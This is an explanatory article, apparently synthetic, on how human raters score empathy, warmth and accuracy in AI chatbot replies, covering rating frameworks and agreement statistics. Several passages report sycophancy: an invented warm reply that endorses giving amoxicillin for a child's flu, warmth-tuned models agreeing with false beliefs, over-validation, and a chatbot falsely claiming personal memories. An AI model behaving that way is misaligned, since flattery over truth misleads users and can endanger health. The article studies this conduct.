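# How human raters judge empathy and warmth in AI responses, and how this differs from judging accuracy

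## What ratings of empathy, warmth and accuracy measure

Researchers and AI companies often ask people to score responses from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on how empathetic, warm or understanding they are. Researchers use the scores to compare models with doctors, counsellors and other people who answer the same messages. Models tend to do well. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites seven studies in which people rated model-written replies as more empathic than human ones. Developers also use the scores in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Other raters score accuracy, which is whether a response's statements are true.

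An invented case shows how ratings of empathy and accuracy can differ. A mother tells a chatbot that her four-year-old daughter has had a fever for two days and tested positive for influenza at a clinic. The mother has barely slept. She plans to give her daughter half a bottle of amoxicillin, an antibiotic left over from an ear infection, because she thinks it will kill the flu virus. She says she feels like a terrible mother for not thinking of it sooner.

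Suppose a mother who hasn't slept for two nights tells three AI models that she thinks amoxicillin will clear her daughter's flu. The first reply is warm and wrong. It says that two nights without sleep would wear anyone down, that her love for her daughter is obvious, and that she is right about the amoxicillin and should start it now. The second is blunt and correct. It reads, in full, "Amoxicillin kills bacteria. Influenza is a virus. Do not give it." The third is warm and correct. It expresses the same sympathy about the lost sleep, explains that amoxicillin doesn't work on viruses, and suggests calling the clinic when it opens and getting urgent help if her daughter struggles to breathe.

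A pharmacist marking for accuracy would fail the reply that recommends amoxicillin and pass the other two. A reader marking for empathy would probably rank the blunt reply last and might rate the two warm ones equally. The mother herself could well like the wrong reply best, since it agrees with her. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of truth or good advice. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) shows a similar difference between warmth and accuracy in two replies to a user who feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The reply from a model fine-tuned for warmth offers only sympathy and agreement, while the original model's reply corrects the belief and offers no sympathy.

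### Perceived empathy

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) describes cognitive empathy as recognising and understanding what another person feels. Emotional empathy, often called affective empathy, is sharing that feeling while staying aware that it is the other person's. Motivational empathy is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it.

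The division is not settled. *Empathy at the Gates*, a paper on moral decision-making, says that critics of empathy often use the word only for feeling with someone and treat compassion as a separate process. A rater who counts wanting to help as part of empathy will give the warm and correct reply credit for its advice about the clinic. Another rater may see the same sentence as practical information unrelated to empathy. Their scores would then differ even though both understood the reply correctly.

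All three parts occur inside a person, and psychologists designed most empathy questionnaires to measure them by asking that person to agree or disagree with statements such as "It upsets me to see someone being treated disrespectfully." Suh and colleagues point out that this method does not work for AI, because nobody can meaningfully interview a system about its "trait empathy". In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) also set the trait aside. They study empathic communication, which means acknowledging a person's emotions and experiences and responding to them sensitively, to help the person feel understood.

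Perceived empathy is how far a reader judges that a response recognises a person's feelings and situation and shows understanding and care. The definition leaves out shared feeling because a reader can see only the words that express it. Suh and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they adapted the three parts of empathy to AI. They replace resonance with whether the user perceives that the system has correctly understood their feelings, and they treat any inner resonance as irrelevant. They also replace the wish to help with behaviour a user can observe, such as a fitting response or signs of interest.

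Under this definition of empathy, two claims that seem contradictory can both be true. Rubin and colleagues hold that current AI neither shares emotions nor cares about anyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports, from a review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues, that people often perceive AI as highly empathic. A high rating is evidence of how readers perceive a text, not of the AI's inner states.

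### Warmth and competence

The concept of warmth comes from a different branch of psychology, the study of how people judge each other. The main theory is the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues put forward in 2002. In this model, people who meet a stranger first judge the stranger's warmth (whether the stranger means them well or ill) and then the stranger's competence (whether the stranger can act on those intentions). *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) lists friendliness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality among the warmth traits, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy among the competence traits. In one line of research that the paper reviews, the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour.

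People seem to judge warmth before competence. They recognize warmth-related words faster than competence-related ones, and after seeing a photograph of a face for a tenth of a second, they judge trustworthiness more reliably than competence. According to Fiske and colleagues, one unfriendly act can undo an impression of warmth, whereas a few mistakes leave a reputation for competence intact, as with the absent-minded professor. These findings are about people judging other people. Warmth and competence are also significant dimensions in how people judge AI agents, according to research cited in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, but the findings about people may not all apply to a few paragraphs of text.

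Ibrahim and colleagues define the warmth of a model's output as the degree to which it leads users to infer positive intent, signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Warmth in this sense overlaps with perceived empathy but is not the same thing. A cheerful reply that wishes a frightened parent a lovely day is warm, but the parent might find no understanding in it. More rarely, a reply can identify exactly what someone is afraid of without sounding friendly.

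*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) splits warmth into trust and sociability. Raters scored both on a scale from −3 to +3 for 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a target, the person or group that the post discusses. In one post, the writer asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". The post got 0 for trust and −3 for sociability in how it portrays religious people. Judging how a post depicts somebody else is a different task from judging the warmth of a reply to oneself, but the example shows that a single warmth score can hide a difference between trust and sociability.

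Competence is an impression of ability, so a response can seem competent even when it is inaccurate. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, a study of trust in robots, measured competence with a scale that Fiske and colleagues had developed for people. Its six items are competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent and skilful. The reply that recommends amoxicillin is confident, and a reader who shares the mother's belief about antibiotics could rate it highly on all six.

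### Relatability, feeling understood and helpfulness

Rating studies use several neighbouring terms, and a score on one of them is weak evidence about another.

Only the person a response was written for can report whether they felt understood. Anyone else has to predict it. In one set of questions that Kumar and colleagues tested, raters make this prediction explicitly by estimating how far reading the response "would make the discloser feel understood". A rater can answer sincerely and still be wrong about the discloser's reaction.

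Relatability is a looser term, which usually means that a reader senses someone like themselves behind the words. The closest measure in a controlled experiment is probably perceived similarity. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured it along with usefulness and trust. In the study, 115 participants, mostly young adults around a university, chatted with a chatbot on an assigned topic. Written instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal for about half of the participants, and did the same with its cognitive and affective empathy for the rest. Participants scored each combination on seven-point scales.

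Raising competence from minimal to medium added 2.56 points to perceived usefulness, while the same step in warmth added 0.67. For perceived similarity, warmth added 0.84 and competence 0.71. In the empathy half of the study, the same step in cognitive empathy raised usefulness by 0.75 points, while affective empathy had no detectable effect on it. A reply therefore seems more useful when it shows a grasp of the problem, but not when it only expresses shared feeling. Two of the four topics were biology and US history, where competence obviously matters to usefulness, though topic made little difference to the results overall. The experimenters also prompted the chatbot to adopt a competent manner, and participants rated how capable it seemed without an answer key.

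Usefulness is close to what AI developers call helpfulness, an overall judgement of how well a response serves the person's need. Raters can weigh warmth and accuracy however they choose when judging it. The word is also ambiguous, because Fiske and colleagues count "helpfulness" among the warmth traits, where it means being disposed to help. A rater asked only "How helpful was this?" may therefore judge kindness, results, or both. The warm but wrong reply would rate well for kindness, even though the mother would give her child a useless drug if she followed it.

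### Why disagreement means different things

Whether a response is accurate doesn't depend on what raters think. Amoxicillin does not act on influenza, even if nine out of ten raters believe it does. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on this when they tested their models on tasks with verifiable answers, namely trivia, medical examination questions and common falsehoods. In practice, accuracy can be hard to establish, because some medical questions have no settled answer and an untrained rater may be consistently wrong. But people who disagree about accuracy can at least look for evidence outside their own judgments.

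A dispute about perceived empathy is different because the score partly measures the reader's reaction. One reader finds "I'm so sorry you're going through this" kind, while another finds it hollow after reading it in too many automated emails. No reference work can show who is right, and there may be no right answer. The text still limits which ratings are plausible. If someone rates the blunt three-sentence reply as showing a deep understanding of the mother's exhaustion, they probably selected that rating by mistake.

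*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) puts this distinction into a statistical model. In the simpler version, each item has one true label, and a rater's answer is that label plus error from the item's difficulty, the rater's stable habits, and passing conditions such as fatigue. The paper gives the example of a claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The true label is "false", so a rater who marks it "unverifiable" twice is wrong both times. In the fuller version, each rater has their own truth, which is a shared reading of the item plus that rater's lasting departure from it. For example, one person may consistently find the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently does not, and both are reliable by their own standards.

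Raters still make errors in the second version, because they misread, get tired and contradict themselves. Asking the same person again is one way to detect these errors. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences for whether one follows from the other and explained their labels. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Annotators who rejected their own earlier answer had made an error by their own standard. The rate of these errors varied a lot between annotators and hardly at all between items. When the researchers instead counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items differed more than annotators did. So the share of disagreement that looks like error depends on what the researchers count as the truth. These data come from only four annotators on a logic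 task, so they are weak evidence of what the shares would be for empathy.

The question and guidance that raters receive can affect how often they agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of twenty people. They asked the first group whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and pairs of raters agreed on 73.9% of judgements. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and pairs agreed on 93.7%. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and pairs agreed on 72.5%, no more than in the first group.

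A researcher could also set a rule for scoring empathy, such as one point for naming the person's feeling and another for asking about it. Raters would then agree much more often, but they would be reporting whether a reply follows the rule rather than how it strikes them. That may still be what a particular study needs.

### Scales, comparisons and blinding

The person who receives a response may rate it, or a third-party rater may score a response meant for someone else. Third-party raters include crowdworkers, who are lay people hired through an online platform, usually with little training, and experts with a background in counselling, communication or medicine. Many studies now also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate responses in place of a person.

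Rating takes one of two basic forms. In the first, the rater scores each response on a scale, typically with three, five or seven points. A scale can show that every response in a set is poor, but raters interpret the points differently, so a strict rater may give a 4 to a response that a generous rater would give a 6. In the second, a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same message and picks the better one. The rater's strictness does not affect the result, because it applies equally to both responses. However, a comparison does not show how good either response is, since the winner may be the less bad of two bad replies, and it counts a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one. Raters might split almost evenly on which of the two warm replies to the mother is more empathic, but they should all agree on which is more accurate.

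In either form, researchers usually blind the raters by withholding who or what wrote each response. What raters are told about authorship, called the source label, affects scores by itself. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, showed people AI-written replies to their own emotional situations and told some of them that a human had written the reply. People rated the replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive. Raters can still guess when the label is withheld, and their guesses can affect scores too. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a "human" reply rated it lower. Blinding also can't hide a reply's tone from someone checking its facts, so a halo effect is possible, where a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of another.

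### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

In the hate speech experiment, raters who answered from personal feeling agreed 73.9% of the time. With only two labels to choose from, people who ignored the posts would still agree much of the time. On a measure that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, that group scored 0.20, while the group with detailed guidelines scored 0.78.

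Empathy scores usually sit on an ordered scale, where a disagreement between 0 and 2 is worse than one between 1 and 2. Weighted kappa takes this into account for two raters. In the version that Kumar and colleagues use, the penalty is the square of the gap between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared disagreement ÷ expected mean squared disagreement)

Suppose raters A and B score the same ten replies for empathy, from 0 (none) to 2 (strong). The table shows how often each combination of scores occurred.

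| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A gives 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B's total | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The raters agree exactly on seven of the ten replies (70%) and differ by one point on the other three. Each of those differences squared is 1, so the observed mean squared disagreement is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30.

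The expected figure is the average squared gap between the same two raters' scores if those scores had nothing to do with the replies. It comes from pairing each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten and averaging the squared gaps over the 100 pairings. A's three 0s add 12 when paired with B's four 1s (12 pairings at 1 each) and 48 when paired with B's four 2s (12 pairings at 4 each). A's five 1s add 10 when paired with B's two 0s and 20 when paired with B's four 2s. A's two 2s add 16 when paired with B's two 0s and 8 when paired with B's four 1s. The sum is 114, so the average is 1.14, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 1.14, or about 0.74.

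If the penalty is the plain gap instead of its square, the same ten replies give a kappa of about 0.63, and if every disagreement counts equally, about 0.55. A reader who sees "kappa = 0.74" therefore needs to know which penalty was used. Textbooks would label 0.74 good or substantial agreement, but Kumar and colleagues consider such labels arbitrary and prefer to ask how well experts agree on the same question.

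In all three disagreements in the table, B gave the higher score. B may just be more generous, but kappa does not show this. Kappa also depends on how the scores are spread out. For example, A and B might both give 2 to eight replies out of ten. On one of the other two, A gives 1 and B gives 2, and on the last the scores are reversed. They agree on 80% of the replies, more than before, but the observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is only 0.18, so weighted kappa falls to −0.11. A batch of uniformly polished AI replies could easily produce scores like these. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* therefore recommends reporting the distribution of scores, and a plain measure such as percentage agreement alongside the chance-corrected one.

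Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two raters or when some raters skip items. It works with any type of scale. Like kappa, it compares observed with expected disagreement, and its values are interpreted in much the same way. It also shares kappa's inability to separate systematic bias from random variation, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In their ratings of social media posts, Ayesh and colleagues got an alpha of 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. Their raters agreed more about warmth (trust and sociability) than about competence, which is some evidence that warmth is not purely subjective.

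Neither statistic shows whether the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness or from real differences between readers. Röttger and colleagues argue that when a study asks for personal judgement, agreement measures at best how subjective the task is, not the quality of the raters or the data. If pharmacists reached an alpha of 0.50 on whether amoxicillin treats influenza, there would be a serious problem with the pharmacists or the question, but the same alpha on whether a reply seems caring might accurately reflect how differently people read it.

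## Writing questions that raters can answer consistently

Raters agree far more on some questions about empathy than on others. Kumar and colleagues asked three communication experts 21 such questions. They mostly agreed on whether a reply gives practical advice or asks about the person's feelings, but often disagreed on whether it communicates understanding.

Researchers can only partly define emotional nuance, relatability and perceived understanding for raters. Perceived understanding is the easiest to define, because a rater can estimate how much a reply would make the person feel understood. Emotional nuance is harder, because raters must decide which feelings a message contains before judging whether the reply reflects them. "Relatable" has several meanings, and each needs its own question.

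### The main sets of questions

The simplest approach is to ask raters one question about empathy. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced Empathetic Dialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 short conversations in which one crowdworker described a time they had felt a particular emotion, such as pride or fear, and another responded. Models then wrote responses, which crowdworkers scored from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) for empathy, relevance and fluency. The empathy question asked whether the responses showed "understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience".

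Later studies kept the label and the five-point scale but changed the question. In *Emily* (2021), a chatbot earned a high empathy score if it perceived the user's emotional state and then brought out positive emotions. Raters in *EmpHi* (2022) judged whether the listener could imagine being in the speaker's situation. A chatbot that tells the mother whose daughter has the flu, "Cheer up, most children are over it in a week!" might score well on the first definition and badly on the second. Human-written responses averaged 4.05 for empathy in *Emily* and 4.19 in the study by Rashkin and colleagues, but raters in the two studies were answering different questions.

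EPITOME, a framework for mental health support, splits empathy into three parts. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed it with clinical psychologists for posts on the peer-support site TalkLife and on Reddit. Raters give each part 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The paper illustrates the levels with replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

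| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: an attempt to learn about what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

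A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

Most of the nine Perceived Empathy items concern the response's effect on the reader. Raters estimate on a seven-point scale how much the response would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. They also rate how much emotional support and practical support it gives, and how much effort the writer put into it.

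In Lend an Ear, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, raters score six supporter behaviours from 1 to 5. Three are desirable: validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding. The other three are faults: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing the person's emotions. Subtracting the fault scores from the desirable scores gives a total between −12 and 12.

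Recipients answer the seven SENSE-7 items themselves, rating each turn of a chatbot they have just talked to from "very poor" to "very good". To write the items, Suh and colleagues gathered concepts from existing scales for people, robots and AI agents, and two of them sorted these into groups. The seven dimensions are:

- affective understanding: recognising the user's feelings
- cognitive understanding: recognising the user's point of view, goals and intentions
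- response appropriateness: adapting to the user's experiences, including when to offer advice
- prosocial expression: showing concern and a desire to help
- interest: showing curiosity about the user's experiences
- contextual understanding: taking account of the user's circumstances and their wider setting
- relational continuity: recalling details from earlier exchanges and using them

All seven concern behaviour that a user can observe. Suh and colleagues dropped inner states partly because a chatbot is difficult to interview, and partly because users see only what they typed and what came back. They add that focusing on inner states encourages people to credit AI with human feelings, and that even a person's empathy varies with context and motivation, so a fixed trait would be a poor model to copy. The wording still requires some inference, because users must judge whether the chatbot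 demonstrates "a desire to help me", which is an inner state, and decide what counts as responding "appropriately".

### How well experts agreed on each question

To compare these questions, Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four collections: Empathetic Dialogues, EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. In each conversation, a human responds to someone with a personal problem. The problems ranged from awkward social moments to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*. The researchers used earlier crowd scores to include strong, weak and middling responses from the first three collections, and picked the Lend an Ear conversations at random.

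The three experts co-wrote the paper. Two were senior communication professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the same material, and crowdworkers provided 2,844 ratings. The LLM judges came close to the experts' level of agreement, but the crowdworkers fell well short of it.

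For each question, the table gives the median and range of weighted kappa across the three possible pairs of the three experts. This kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings.

| Question about | Framework | Median kappa | Lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical support | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.69–0.81 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.74–0.84 |
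| Shifting focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.52–0.82 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.62–0.73 |
| Effort | Perceived Empathy | 0.66 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Validated | Perceived Empathy | 0.65 | 0.59–0.69 |
| Understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Affirmed | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.49–0.65 |
| Emotional support | Perceived Empathy | 0.59 | 0.59–0.74 |
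| Accepted | Perceived Empathy | 0.57 | 0.43–0.58 |
| Cared for | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Seen | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.35–0.56 |
| Relevance | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.49 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.37–0.47 |
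| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.25–0.58 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.26–0.62 |
| Fluency | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 | 0.11–0.41 |

Raters can answer most of the questions at the top by pointing to words in the reply. They can see whether it gives advice, and usually whether it asks about the person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues argue that raters agree less when they have to guess what the writer intended or what the other person felt, because a transcript shows neither.

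That explanation doesn't fit every row. Raters can't see effort any more than intention, yet the experts agreed on it fairly well, perhaps because they treated a long, detailed reply as a sign of effort. They also agreed better on whether a reply would make someone feel understood (0.60) than on whether the supporter used paraphrasing to show understanding (0.43), although only the second question names a behaviour. Agreement was lowest on fluency, which looks like the easiest question. Most of the replies were probably easy to read, so the low kappa may only reflect how little the scores varied.

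The figure for interpretations is low largely because one expert disagreed with the other two. Those two agreed with each other at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The third expert seems to have read the question differently, which EPITOME's definition makes possible. Sharma and colleagues counted paraphrasing, speculating about the person's feelings and describing a similar experience of one's own as ways to communicate understanding. A rater who sees only the short question, whether the response "communicates an understanding", could easily leave out describing a similar experience. A written list of what counts might remove much of the disagreement.

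The table is limited evidence about wording because the experts answered each question only for the 50 conversations in that question's collection. A difference between two rows may therefore come from the conversations as well as the questions. A better test would have the same raters answer both versions of a question about the same replies.

The experts also worked without a detailed manual or practice rounds, so Kumar and colleagues treat the experts' agreement as a lower limit. They note that trained coders using another framework for supportive messages reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

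Sharma and colleagues trained their crowdworkers on ten examples with automatic feedback, discussed the instructions with them by phone, and then had them rate 20 replies, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers dropped two people at that stage and later spot-checked the others' work. Raters also highlighted the words that justified each score, so a researcher can see whether two people gave a reply the same score for the same reason. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.69. As with the hate speech guidelines, this agreement may show only that raters learned the researchers' definition.

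Describing the points on a scale can also help. *E-CORE* (2023) gave its three raters written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5 for fluency, and told them to use 2 or 4 when they hesitated between two of these. Across fluency, relevance and empathy, the raters' scores correlated at 0.64 on average. This means they tended to rank replies similarly, but they may not have given the same scores, because a strict rater's scores can correlate perfectly with a generous rater's.

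A pilot can reveal that a scale has more points than raters need. In the EPITOME data, raters scored 293 of 10,143 replies (about 3%) as "weak" on interpretations, so the three-point scale was close to a yes-or-no question in practice.

### When several items measure the same thing

A study that reports nine empathy scores may have only one or two separate findings if raters who score a reply high on "validated" nearly always score it high on "affirmed" and "seen" too.

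The variance inflation factor, or VIF, measures this overlap. The researcher predicts one item's scores from all the other items and notes R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains. Then:

VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

An item's variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1 if the other items explain none of its variation, 2 if they explain half, and 10 if they explain 90%. Kumar and colleagues found values above 10 in the experts' ratings for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy items. For each of those eight, an expert's scores on the other items therefore explain more than 90% of the variation. The items barely measure separate things, and their average mostly reflects one general impression counted many times.

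All three Empathetic Dialogues items also had values above 10, even though fluency and empathy clearly mean different things. A high VIF shows that scores moved together in one set of conversations, not that the items have the same meaning. If the people who wrote clumsy sentences also tended to ignore the other person's feelings, fluency and empathy scores would rise and fall together. A set that included fluent but cold replies would probably separate the two scores.

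Averaging scores across dimensions can hide specific faults, as the SENSE-7 ratings show. Suh and colleagues had 2,324 chatbot turns that users had scored on all seven dimensions. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely items rise and fall together, was 0.961 out of a possible 1, high enough by the usual standards to treat the seven items as a single scale. Yet in 195 of those turns (8.4%), the user rated one dimension good and another poor. About one turn in eight had at least one poor rating, but only 2.4% were poor on all seven, so most replies with a poor rating were poor on only some dimensions. A developer who wants to fix the chatbot needs the separate scores for those turns, while a study that only ranks models could ask fewer questions and lose little information.

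Overlapping items also tire raters. One way to reduce the overlap is to test the full list with a small pilot group, keep one item from each set whose scores rise and fall together, and use the time saved to rate more replies. It would be sensible to keep both "practical support" and "understood", because a reply can easily have one without the other.

### What a count of behaviours leaves out

Emotional nuance would be much easier to rate if raters had a list of the feelings in each message and ticked the ones a reply names. Raters would seldom disagree, but the checklist wouldn't count feelings that a reply recognizes without naming. The mother's message contains exhaustion, worry about her daughter, and guilt. The reply "That's so much to carry on no sleep, and you're still trying to do right by her" doesn't name worry or guilt, though many readers would think it caught both. A reply that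 says "You feel exhausted, worried and guilty" would get full marks even though it sounds impersonal.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, though they use the six Lend an Ear behaviours as their main measure. They write that "simplistic rubrics" often fail to capture empathic communication, because the same phrase can be validating in one conversation and patronising in another.

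They also tested whether the behaviour scores match ordinary judgement. An LLM judge scored conversations in which people had tried to support a role-playing chatbot. Then 150 participants saw pairs of these conversations about the same problem and chose the one with better empathic communication. When the totals differed by one point, participants chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is about chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. A curve fitted to all the choices gave lower figures, 65% at five points and 79% at ten. The total can separate a good conversation from a bad one, but a difference of a point or two between models would mean very little to a reader. The participants were third-party raters, so their choices don't show which conversation a person in trouble would have preferred.

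A count doesn't penalize repetition. In the same study, Kumar and colleagues had four AI models play the supporter. The models scored highly but used similar phrases and tactics. On a scale where 0 means a message is identical to another in the sample, the models' messages averaged about 0.2 and a random selection of human messages about 0.44. A user who gets "That sounds really hard" every evening would notice the repetition, but raters who score one reply at a time can't see it.

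Some behaviours are only good up to a point. The Lend an Ear item on validation gives a supporter a higher score for validating more, and has no score for validating too much. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Northwestern University that "there's such a thing as over-validation", as when a model avoids a hard truth by assuring someone that they did everything right. The warm and wrong reply to the mother would score well on this item because it agrees with her about the amoxicillin.

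Advice raises the opposite problem. The mother said she was going to use amoxicillin and didn't ask whether it works, so the warm and correct reply might lose points for unsolicited advice. The rule against unsolicited advice comes from research on emotional support, where people who want to be heard often dislike being told what to do. It is a bad rule for a message that contains a medical mistake. A study of health questions should drop the item or limit it to advice that doesn't address a risk.

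### Whether a message calls for empathy at all

Researchers need to decide which messages call for empathy before raters score the replies. If someone asks only whether amoxicillin treats influenza, "No, it kills bacteria, and influenza is a virus" is a good answer. But a rater who has to score its empathy from 1 to 5 will probably give it a 1, and the average score will wrongly suggest a flaw.

Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, made this a separate rating task. Before there is any answer, raters read the patient's question and decide whether emotional reactions and interpretations, two parts of EPITOME, apply to it. The researchers left out explorations because they were studying single answers, not conversations. They drew up a list of cues from 300 real questions that patients had sent to online health services. Strong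 negative emotion, serious symptoms and worry about a relative call for an emotional reaction. Distressing uncertainty about one's health, or symptoms that affect someone emotionally, call for an interpretation. Routine health management, neutral descriptions of symptoms and purely factual or hypothetical questions call for neither. The mother's message has several cues for an emotional reaction, and the bare question about amoxicillin has none.

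Two trained lay raters in Pakistan applied the cues to 1,296 questions. They agreed on 76% of the questions for emotional reactions (kappa 0.52) and 69% for interpretations (kappa 0.40). Deciding whether a question calls for empathy is about as subjective as judging whether a reply shows it.

Much of the disagreement concerned distress that patients had implied but not expressed. One researcher reviewed 50 such cases and concluded that more than half could reasonably be judged either way. For example, one rater saw distressing uncertainty in a question about pain and the menstrual cycle, while the other saw a request for a diagnosis. The study had only two raters, so it can't show how a wider group of readers would divide.

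Other cases depended on medical knowledge. GPT-4o labelled the same questions and marked 100 of them as describing symptoms serious enough to need an emotional reaction when neither rater had. The researcher checked 25 of these and agreed with GPT-4o on 10, including one about complications after a liver transplant. In another 11, GPT-4o had overrated the seriousness of vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental work. The remaining four were borderline. A lay rater may see no need for sympathy because they don't realise how ill the patient is.

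Suh and colleagues added a "not applicable" option for every turn. Users judged that empathy applied to only 45.9% of 6,997 turns in their own conversations, many of which were about ordinary work. Without the option, more than half of the scores would have rated empathy where the user thought it didn't apply. However, a rater might choose the option for a cold reply that should have scored badly. Asking raters whether the message calls for empathy before they see any reply avoids this.

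### Rewriting "Is this response relatable?"

Raters asked "Is this response relatable?" first have to decide what "relatable" means. One might look for signs that the writer has been through the same thing, another might consider how well the reply fits the person's situation, and a third might judge whether it sounds like something a friend would write.

The frameworks differ on whether sharing a similar experience is good. In one of the EPITOME conversations that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, someone writes that their grandfather's death had no effect on them. The person replying begins with "Same" and explains that they hadn't been close to their own grandfather, that feeling so normal made them feel "less human", and that it eventually caught up with them. Describing a similar experience counts as a strong interpretation under EPITOME, but the same sentences could count as shifting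 the focus to oneself under Lend an Ear.

A researcher could replace the vague item with these questions:

| Possible meaning | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The writer has been through it | Does the response describe a similar experience, either the writer's own or someone else's? | Yes or no |
| The story doesn't take over | If so, does the response come back to the person's own situation afterwards? | Yes or no |
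| The reply fits this person | Which of these details from the person's message does the response take up? | Ticks on a list written for each message |
| The person would feel understood | How far would reading this response make the person feel understood? | 1 to 7 |
| The writer seems like me | How similar to you does the writer of this response seem? | 1 to 7 |

Raters can answer the first three questions by looking at the text. Agreement on shifting the focus to oneself was 0.70, so raters would probably answer the first two fairly consistently, though only a pilot can confirm this. The fourth question asks for a prediction, and agreement among experts on it was 0.60. Recipients can answer it directly if the researcher changes "the person" to "you". Raters should disagree on the last question because they are different people, so the spread of their answers is more useful than one average.

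Someone other than the raters should also check the AI responses and mark any claims to personal experiences the AI hasn't had. If a chatbot tells the mother, "I remember nights like that with my own son", the sentence is false but may score well on the first question. Raters who don't know who wrote the reply can't catch this, and telling them would undo the blinding.

These questions still don't establish whether a shared experience is welcome. The person whose grandfather died may have been relieved to read "Same", while someone else could have found it dismissive, and the words alone don't determine which. The questions also leave out humour, rhythm and choice of words, which can make a reply sound like a friend's even when it mentions no shared experience and few details. To combine the answers into a single relatability score, a researcher would have to decide how much a similar story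 counts compared with a well-chosen detail, and different readers would weight these differently.

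## Choosing who rates: recipients, crowdworkers, experts or language models

Different kinds of rater can answer the same question differently, partly because they have different information. The mother whose daughter has the flu knows how a reply made her feel and what she left out of her message, such as whether a doctor brushed her off last week. But she is exhausted, has nothing to compare the reply with, and may be grateful for any kind word. A crowdworker has only her message, which may be the thirtieth they have read that afternoon, and has to guess how she would react. A communication expert also has to guess, but knows the research on which replies tend to comfort people. An LLM judge can score thousands of replies overnight, but only from the text and its instructions.

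### How crowdworkers and language models compare with experts

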